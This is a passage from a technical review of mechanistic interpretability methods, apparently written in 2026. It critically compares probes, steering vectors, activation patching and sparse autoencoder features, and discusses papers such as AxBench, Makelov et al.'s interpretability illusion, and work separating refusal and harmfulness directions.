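One ranking ordered the features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, their alignment with the probe. The other ordered them by the model's sensitivity to each feature, measured as the average size of the derivative of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit with respect to $f_i$. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, and the rank correlation between the rankings was 0.10.

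Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. But ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's score by a relative 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features. A further comparison used sets of 16 features and averaged the results over five runs.

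| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest model sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Sensitivity alone did no better than alignment alone. Ablation subtracts $f_i d_i$, so its effect is roughly $f_i$ times the derivative. Neither ranking takes $f_i$ into account, so a feature can top both lists and be off on every prompt. The set in the first row does take $f_i$ into account, and it flipped almost as many answers as the whole direction. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the shared features' success to their being both active and aligned, but the selection doesn't measure whether they are active. The five sets don't include the obvious comparison, which would rank features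 by $f_i$ times the derivative as an estimate of their use.

The ablations didn't simply break the model. It always answered "True" or "False", and ablating the shared features removed only 5.7% of the activation's length, compared with 13.9% for the most probe-aligned features. But the difference between groups was smaller when the researchers chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Ablating shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, and ablating probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

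The flips were also almost all from "True" to "False". In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed in that direction and 4 in the other. This is partly because the model had answered "True" 710 times, but "True" answers also changed at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% for "False" answers. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Such flips can occur even if the features don't distinguish true statements from false ones. Setting a feature to zero removes its average level as well as its variation, so a feature that pushed every statement equally towards "True" would produce the same pattern. Setting each feature to its average instead would help tell these possibilities apart.

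The study covers one model, one layer, one dictionary and one task. It also leaves out a logistic-regression probe that classified the statements just as well, because the features with the largest weights depended on the regularisation setting. Only about 4 of the top 30 features were the same at the two extreme settings, so it makes little sense to ask which features such a probe relies on.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

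Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, looked for cases where a model's activations contain the right answer but its reply is wrong. They trained a linear probe only on questions whose premises agree with common sense. They then applied it to 80 questions from the causal reasoning benchmark CLadder with premises that contradict common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer supported by the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5% of the time. The gap of about 50 points did not close in larger models.

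Some of the controls are convincing. The probe still scored at least 91.9% at two layers fixed in advance, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the result. It also beat a probe trained on shuffled labels by 30 to 36 points, and the logit lens at the same depth scored only 50 to 58%.

Another control, the balance of "yes" and "no" answers, does not rule out blind answering, although Ding and Zhang take it to do so. The right answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the questions, so always answering "yes" would score 47.5% and always answering "no" would score 52.5%. Both scores are within the observed range. Scores near 50% also do not fit Ding and Zhang's description of models reverting to common sense, which should give the wrong answer to nearly all of these questions.

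It is also unclear what the probe reads. Its training pairs ask whether A causes B and whether B causes A, so the correct answer is partly entangled with the form of the question, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge. They therefore wrote stricter questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. In Qwen-14B, both the probe and the model's answers were always right on these questions, so they provide no example of a gap between the two. When they held out two related families of questions from the probe's training, its accuracy on one family fell to 8%, while the model still answered perfectly.

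The direction does have some effect on the output. In Qwen-7B, Ding and Zhang measured how much the next-word probabilities differed between a question and its reversed version, using 30 pairs on which the premises and common sense agree. Erasing the direction removed 96% of that difference, while erasing a random one removed almost none. Yet changing only the activation's value along the direction never moved accuracy by more than 2.5 points. Replacing the entire activation with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers, but they did this at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the activation is close to a finished answer.

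On the questions that contradict common sense, Qwen-7B scored 26% when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% when asked to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A" as lettered options. So the model can use the information, but the yes-or-no format often keeps it from doing so.

A probe may also succeed by combining information in ways that the model does not. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) found that probes on vision-language models were better at identifying the items in a correct solution than at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. For this reason, the paper doesn't conclude that the model had solved the problem internally.

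*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) steered Llama and Qwen models towards states such as pain or joy, then had them choose from lettered answers. A classifier could read the injected condition from the last layer, at the position that produces the answer. In Llama, the score for "pain" changed by −0.01, compared with +1.06 for "joy" and +2.22 for "ocean". No later layer could have used the information, so the final readout evidently did not turn it into the word "pain". But the researchers did not save the classifier's last-layer accuracy for pain specifically, so pain may have been harder to decode than the other states.

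Logical validity raises the same issue, because a valid argument can have an unbelievable conclusion. Klein cites Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026), who study whether a decodable direction drives behaviour, as part of the evidence that a model may not use what a probe can accurately read. Some directions in this area do affect answers, however. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) found that steering with a plausibility vector biases judgements of validity, and that steering with a validity vector biases judgements of plausibility. This makes a selective test hard to run, because removing a "validity" direction could change a model's judgements by disturbing plausibility, even if the model hardly used validity.

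### Unused here or unused everywhere

Each of these experiments tests one layer, one output and one set of inputs, so the model may still use the concept elsewhere.

In BERT, for example, removing phrase boundaries from the final layer had almost no effect, but removing them from the middle layers did some damage when BERT had to predict masked words. In Huang and Chang's shape-counting model, by contrast, the summary vector mattered only at the end. BERT could also rebuild deleted information. When the words were not masked, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers reduced the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Ablating a concept at one layer therefore may not keep it out of later layers.

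Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. The models' activations encoded how deeply nested each position was and how far apart brackets were in the nesting structure. Ablating the directions for depth or distance had almost no effect. But blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random link. These results suggest that the models look up the matching bracket without using depth or distance. However, other interventions, on the vectors that determine where the models attend, suggested that the same directions help to find the match.

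A concept can also affect only later words. A model reading "Maria" may encode a gender that has no effect on the next word but determines a pronoun ten words later, when attention retrieves it from the name. An experiment that measures only the next word would miss this effect.

Redundancy can completely hide a model's use of a concept. Suppose a layer holds two copies of a concept and the model answers "yes" if either copy is positive. Removing one copy never changes the answer, so each looks unused when tested alone, but removing both turns every "yes" into "no".

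Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, suggest that the image-and-text model Emu3 holds redundant copies of spatial information. Ablating a direction in its early layers hurt nearly the same tasks as doing so in its late layers, with a correlation of 0.97. But if the copies were redundant, removing one should do little harm, because the other would still supply the information. A single signal that passes through both sets of layers would explain the result at least as well.

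The same study provides stronger evidence that models use spatial information in their image-generation pathway. BAGEL and Janus-Pro have separate pathways for understanding images and for generating them, and probes could read spatial information from both pathways. Removing one direction associated with generation damaged text-only spatial reasoning more than symbolic reasoning, by a margin of 17 percentage points in BAGEL and 8 in Janus-Pro. Removing the corresponding understanding direction caused broad damage, because it overlapped with components the models need for all tasks. This test therefore can't show whether the models use the spatial information in the understanding pathway.

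When steering along a direction has no effect, that is weaker evidence that a model doesn't use a concept than when removing the concept does no damage. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested Pythia language models of six sizes at eight stages of training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first stage, but steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a Gemma model. Xun concludes that the models increasingly ignore the variable. But probe directions are often poor steering directions, and the answer also became easier to read from the models' outputs as training went on, so something must have carried it to the outputs, even if the probe's direction did not.

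The reply that the information may be used elsewhere also has limits. Nobody can test every layer, task and later word, so no negative result can rule it out. It becomes testable only when someone specifies where the information is used, as Sharma and colleagues did with attention. Some information may also have no use anywhere in the model. Elazar and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that models encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them.

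## Dictionary features that detect a concept and features that produce it

Steering along the direction $d_i$ of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature makes certain words more likely. A name that describes the text that activates the feature may not describe those words, and vice versa.

### Scoring each end

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature one score for detecting a concept and another for producing it. They apply the logit lens to $d_i$ as if it were an activation, and keep the 20 highest-ranked tokens as the feature's word list $L$.

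For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each where the activation peaks. If $T$ is the set of these peak tokens, the score is the fraction that also appears in the word list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up very strongly. They find the token in $L$ that ranks highest as the next word, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and compute

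$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

A high output score means that the push makes a word from the list a likely next word.

One feature in layer 8 is active on "primary", which is also the top word on its list. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect on the topic, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A feature in layer 22, whose top word is "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

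Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both.

The definitions of the two scores partly explain this split. Both scores use the same word list, so a feature can score high on both only if it is active on words that it also promotes as the next word. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so such a feature would be of little use to a model. A feature that helps to predict "hair" should be active on the word before it, such as "her", and its input score would then be 0 however reliably it detected that context. The exceptions fit this explanation. One feature in layer 18 scored 0.87 for input and 0.22 for output.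 The top word on its list was "contact", but steering with it produced "lenses", a word further down the list. A low input score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a bad detector. The output score ignores any effect on words after the next one, so a feature with a low output score may still affect later words.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use an AI agent to describe in ordinary language both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. The agent proposes the two descriptions, tests them with new prompts and with steering, and revises them. Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, 215 got descriptions that passed the tests for both input and output.

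| Relation between the two ends | Share of features | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

A language model helped sort the features into these groups, and the line between "same" and "related" is a matter of judgement. Still, the small size of the last group suggests that what a feature detects is seldom unrelated to what it produces. A label based on what a feature detects usually gives some idea of its effect on the output, but in these results it describes that effect accurately less than a third of the time.

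### A benchmark for both tasks

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests detection and steering on the same concepts. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are Neuronpedia's descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models, so every concept has a feature that supposedly matches it.

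In the detection task, each method scores passages that a language model wrote with or without the concept. Some passages without the concept are deliberately hard to classify, such as those that use a related word in a different sense. Methods that need training get 144 labelled examples per concept. Performance is measured by AUROC, as it is for probes.

In the steering task, the model answers ten everyday instructions while a method pushes it towards the concept. A judge model rates each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). Half of the instructions serve to choose the steering strength and the other half to evaluate it. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

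$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The combined score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from their own runs of the benchmark. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge rated the response 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, giving a combined score of 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, and scored 0.

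The table shows the averages that Wu and colleagues reported over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature that best detects the concept in training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
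| SAE, feature with the matching name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |

The three best detection methods were statistically tied. Prompting steered best by a wide margin. The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered less than half as well, which agrees with the earlier comparisons of probing and steering directions.

In these dictionaries, SAE features whose names matched the concept did badly at both detection and steering. Choosing the feature instead by its performance on labelled examples raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

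One direction can both detect a concept and make the model write about it. Wu and colleagues introduced a method, ReFT-r1, whose training objective rewards a single vector for both. ReFT-r1 nearly matched the best detectors and steered better than any other method that adds a vector to the activations.

Much of the detection task consists of recognizing vocabulary, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. The SAEs' poor results are also partly due to the feature names. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

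### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues reply that SAEs steered badly on AxBench because the benchmark used the wrong features. They reran the steering task on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only concept-feature pairs in which the feature's output score passed a threshold.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
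| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They report a nearly threefold improvement by comparing the filtered scores with the original AxBench results. The filtered scores are 1.9 times those of their own unfiltered rerun at layer 20, and only 1.2 times at layer 31. The rest of the reported improvement must come from other differences between the experiments, such as the judge model and the sample of instructions. The scores for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting also come from the original experiment, so the SAEs' apparent lead over ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is unreliable.

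The filter also removes concepts from the test, so the SAE average covers only the pairs that passed, while the other methods had to steer towards all 500 concepts. The filter doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature fails it.

The reply does support the claim that some SAE features steer well, and its output score offers a way to look for them that needs only one forward pass per feature and no labelled data. It doesn't show that these features are also good detectors. Arad and colleagues tested only steering on AxBench, and most features with high output scores had input scores near zero. But the input score can miss good detectors, so it is unclear how much detection suffers when features are chosen by output score. A monitor that relies on such a feature to flag a concept in text would need a separate test.

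Later benchmark results are mixed. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored how well each steered its model before and after filtering the features. Filtering by output score raised the average steering score by a factor of 1.7 to 1.8 on every model. Their own filter selects the features that most change how concentrated the next-word probabilities are, regardless of which words are affected. It raised the averages by a further 13 to 41%, but the comparison favours their method because they chose the best group of features for each SAE by trying several groups on the steering task.

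Liu and colleagues found no such benefit at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They averaged steering scores over filters that kept different numbers of features. Their figures imply that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering, though the average could hide a gain at the strictest thresholds. When a language model chose the features, using descriptions of their inputs and outputs and the test scores of those descriptions, the result was 23% better than with no filter.

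Wang and colleagues also tested whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better. They measured interpretability by whether a language model could predict from a feature's description which texts would activate it. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, so the two measures agreed on which of two dictionaries was better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test compared whole dictionaries, so it doesn't directly show whether a well-described feature steers better than a badly described one in the same dictionary.

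The best evidence against a sharp split between detectors and producers comes from Jørgensen and Hansen, who chose and named features mainly by what they detect. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users add tags such as "baseball", and measured how well each feature's activity in a post predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs. With tags from several of the site's forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though less well than prompting. Leaving out the output score made the results only modestly worse.

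This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help. A likely explanation is that AxBench needed a feature for every concept on a fixed list, however poor the best match was, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the best matches among all their tags. Their tags are also simpler than Neuronpedia's descriptions, and prompting also worked better with these tags. The success may not carry over to other models, because the same procedure failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different collection of SAEs.

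### When steering one concept moves others

AxBench rates one target concept at a time, so a feature could score well while also changing the tone or tense of the text. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar that set each sentence's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences.

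When the features were only read, the concepts looked well separated, because most features were informative about just one of the four properties. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over many features, so a probe generally needed about ten of them to read a concept as well as it could.

They then steered with the feature that correlated best with each value, such as "science" or "past tense", setting it to five times its maximum activation. Probes on the final layer measured how far every value moved. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-odds of value $j$ when they steered with the feature for value $i$. The selectivity of that feature is

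$$\frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_{ij}|}$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other properties. A "science" feature loses selectivity if it changes sentiment, but not if it makes "fantasy" less likely. They also computed an independence score, which compares the effect on a value of its own feature with the summed effects of the features for other properties.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the kind of SAE and how strongly concepts correlated in its training data, and average independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76. So on average the unintended effects together were larger than the intended one, though a few features did much better. Because the denominator adds up the effects on several values, a selectivity of 0.25 still means that the target moved about twice as much as a typical unrelated value.

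Mueller and colleagues found almost no interaction between features, so interference is unlikely to explain the side effects. Steering with two features at once had nearly the same effect as adding up their separate effects ($R^2$ of 0.98 or higher). Additive effects can still be unselective. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the log-odds of "science" and 1 to those of "positive", while another adds 1 and 3. Together they add 3 and 4, though each feature changes both concepts. Effects always add like this when the output depends linearly on the activations.

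Some of the spillover may reflect what the model has learned about language. If scientific writing uses the passive more often than fiction does, a push towards science should make the passive more likely, even if the feature represents only science. The pushes were also large, and the probes had not been trained on activations like the steered ones, although they separated the concepts well on normal text. The study covers four concepts in artificial sentences and two small models, so it shows that this kind of failure happens but not how common it is in practice.

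Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the final-layer probes, calculated as each feature's activation times its gradient. This addresses the objection that they had steered with input features when they needed output features. The effects became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Choosing features only for a large effect on the target does not exclude those that also affect other concepts.

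## Directions that change the output without encoding the named concept

In the toy layer, steering along $h_3$ changes the output even though $h_3$ is otherwise always 0. Such clear cases are rare in trained networks. An activation that changes the output usually encodes some information, but not necessarily the concept that researchers name it after.

### An intermediate step in a count

Huang and Chang's shape-counting model is a 12-layer vision transformer. Its summary vector and the vector for each image cell have 768 numbers each. Each image held one to ten shapes, either one-cell squares or three-cell rectangles. Because every shape filled its cells exactly, researchers could patch a shape by replacing the vectors of its cells. The model counted perfectly on both training and test images.

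The basic experiment used an image with a square and a rectangle, and a copy without the rectangle. In the early layers, patching had the expected effect. Copying the rectangle's vectors into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and overwriting those vectors with ones from empty cells in the two-shape run changed it from 2 to 1.

The square is in both images, so copying its vector from the two-shape run into the one-shape run replaces a square with the same square and doesn't change the number of shapes on the grid. In the middle layers, this patch nevertheless changed the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. The square's vector must have contained information about the rest of the image.

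Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from one randomly chosen shape vector per image. Accuracy rose gradually through the middle layers and passed 90% only in the final layers, where patching the shape vectors no longer changed the answer.

Huang and Chang took an image with one rectangle and three squares and made a version with only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vectors from the four-shape run into the rectangle-only run raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), but had no lasting effect at layers 9 to 11. Copying one square's vectors as well raised the answer to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but copying two squares' vectors never raised it to 4. These results suggest that the middle-layer vectors push the answer towards the other image's count without transferring that count.

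Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention collects partial information from the shape vectors in the middle layers and assembles the count in the summary vector, after which the shape vectors no longer affect the answer. The architecture partly guarantees this loss of influence, because the classifier reads only the summary vector and nothing in a shape vector can reach it after the last attention step.

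The probe gives weaker evidence than the patch. It was trained to distinguish ten counts using about 750 vectors, fewer than the 768 numbers in each vector. The patch in the basic experiment only had to change the answer between 1 and 2. A vector that distinguished "one shape" from "more than one" could do that and still do badly on the probe's task, so the middle-layer vectors may encode something simpler than an exact count. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, all with one trained model.

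### A patch that wakes an idle pathway

A patch along one direction combines part of one activation with the rest of another, and the model may never produce that combination. Patching can therefore mislead, even though it looks safer than steering because it inserts values from real runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how such a patch can appear to find a concept in a layer that does not pass it on.

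Suppose a layer holds $h_1 = c$ and $h_2 = 0$, where $c$ is +1 or −1. The later layers ignore $h_1$, and $c$ also reaches them by a route that skips this layer:

$$y = c + 0h_1 + 2h_2$$

Normally $y = c$. An input with $c = -1$ has activation $(-1, 0)$. Suppose we patch it along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with $c = +1$. The two activations differ by $(2, 0)$, and that difference has projection $\sqrt{2}$ onto $v$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$. The activation becomes $(0, 1)$ and the output becomes $-1 + 2 = 1$, as if $c$ had changed.

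Yet this layer doesn't pass on $c$. Replacing the whole activation with $(1, 0)$ leaves the output at −1. Patching $h_1$ alone also has no effect, because nothing downstream uses it, and neither does patching $h_2$ alone, because it is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ disconnected and $h_2$ dormant. The direction $v$ has components along both, so patching along $v$ uses the variation in $h_1$ to change $h_2$, which changes the output. The projection onto $v$ encodes $c$ only through $h_1$, which has no effect on the output.

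The product $u_v$ defined earlier does not detect this, because along $v$ it is $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2} = 2$, the whole output difference. Along the perpendicular direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ it is −2, so the layer's total is zero. A claim that a model uses one direction therefore also requires checking the whole layer.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts say that Mary and John went to the store, then stop just before naming the person John gave something to, so the next word should be "Mary". An earlier analysis had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. It had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8.

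They trained one direction in that MLP's 3,072 hidden numbers and another in the residual stream just after it, rewarding patches that made the model answer as if the names had swapped places. Since the MLP's output has only 768 numbers, at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space are disconnected from the output. For the residual stream, they counted as connected only what the three main name-copying heads read. In the table, the shift is the average percentage by which a patch reduces the logit difference between the two names, so 100% means a tie.

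| Patched part | Shift, MLP | Answers flipped, MLP | Shift, residual stream | Answers flipped, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, which cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect in both tests. Makelov and colleagues also found a more effective MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices.

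### The reply, and what survives it

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the training method, which some of them had developed. They argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. Their example is a network from the original paper with $h = (x, 0, x)$ and $y = 0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, in which $h_3$ carries the signal. The connected part of the $h_3$ direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching the full direction from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ gives an output of 5, but patching only the connected part gives 1.8.

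That gap comes from leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length one would make matters worse, but rescaling closes the gap, since a patch along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ gives the full 5. The test still can't separate the two directions here, because the illusory direction in this network, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, has the same connected part after rescaling and so passes too. This happens because the layer as a whole does carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the layer can swap the roles of the two directions. The objection doesn't affect the evidence from GPT-2's MLP, where patching the whole layer did not help.

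Wu and colleagues also consider a flip rate of 4.2% a failure to find any structure, given that GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes almost half of the logit difference matters even if it seldom flips the answer alone. A large relative shift can be trivial if the model was nearly undecided before patching, but the average logit difference here was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so these shifts were not trivial.

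Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one answer and would probably not generalise.

The two groups agree about most of the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the residual stream direction flipped about 70% of answers and the MLP direction about 4%. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as a normal feature of distributed representations. Their objection leaves intact the narrower claim that a successful patch along a trained direction doesn't show that the model sends the concept through that layer when nobody intervenes.

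Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, extend this concern to other interventions. They found that SAE reconstructions, patches along trained directions and steering with mean differences all produced activations outside the natural distribution. They call this harmless if the discrepancy doesn't affect later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a computation that natural inputs never use.

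One of their examples steers with the mean difference between two classes. Activations of class A are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and those of class B are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. A unit in the next layer computes $\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, which is 0 for all four. Adding the mean difference, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the first class B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5, and the network classifies the input as A. The steering succeeds only through a unit that outputs 0 for every real member of class A. With the other class B activation, the same vector works through a unit that class A does use, so one can't distinguish the two cases from the success rate alone.

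### Refusing a request and judging it harmful

A direction can also control a response without controlling the judgement that normally leads to it. Researchers have often assumed that the refusal direction in chat models also represents whether a request is harmful. The two are easy to confuse because models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting tokens after the request. At the end of the request, activations for these cases were closer to those for other requests of the same harmfulness, but at the end of the prompt they were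 closer to those for requests with the same outcome, answered or refused.

Subtracting the average activation at the first position for harmless requests from the average for harmful requests gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals alone can't distinguish the two.

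To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model's output was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The unchanged "No" could mean that the judgement stayed the same, or that the refusal direction promotes "No" whatever the judgement is. A harmful request helps distinguish these explanations, because the right answer is then "Certainly". In Zhao and colleagues' example, adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No". A direction that meant "this is harmful" should have reinforced "Certainly", so this result suggests that the direction promotes words of refusal. In the discussion under their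 forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they accept that the direction may elicit such words directly instead of a decision to decline. Critics of steering experiments on evaluation awareness raise a similar objection.

The experiment supports the harmfulness direction better, since steering along it produced refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, and a general push towards refusal would not produce both. *HARC* (2026) likewise treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions. But Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, so there may be no single direction for harm.

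### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Research on editing facts raises the same issue for whole layers. In causal tracing, researchers try to locate a fact by adding noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Space Needle", until the model no longer produces "Seattle". They then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. If the model produces "Seattle" again, those activations carried information about the answer. The editing method ROME changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a different answer for that subject, and its developers used causal tracing to choose the layer.

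*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better in the layers that causal tracing identifies as storing the fact. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already completed correctly. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

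ROME worked so well at nearly every layer that there was little variation in its success for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted little for three other editing methods and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points, though much of the variance remained. Tracing helped most clearly when the task was to produce the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is nearly what tracing itself measures.

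Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation for why a ROME edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. The edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in the MLP's hidden activations, which can activate a dormant pathway. When they removed the disconnected part of these directions, the interventions lost almost all their effect. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that has built up in others.

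Later work has mostly confirmed that tracing is a poor guide to single layers, though it is better at finding a broad region. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives examples in which tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing both pointed to the early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, as in ordinary language models. The best layers for tracing and for editing overlapped but did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose their editing layers by direct measurement.

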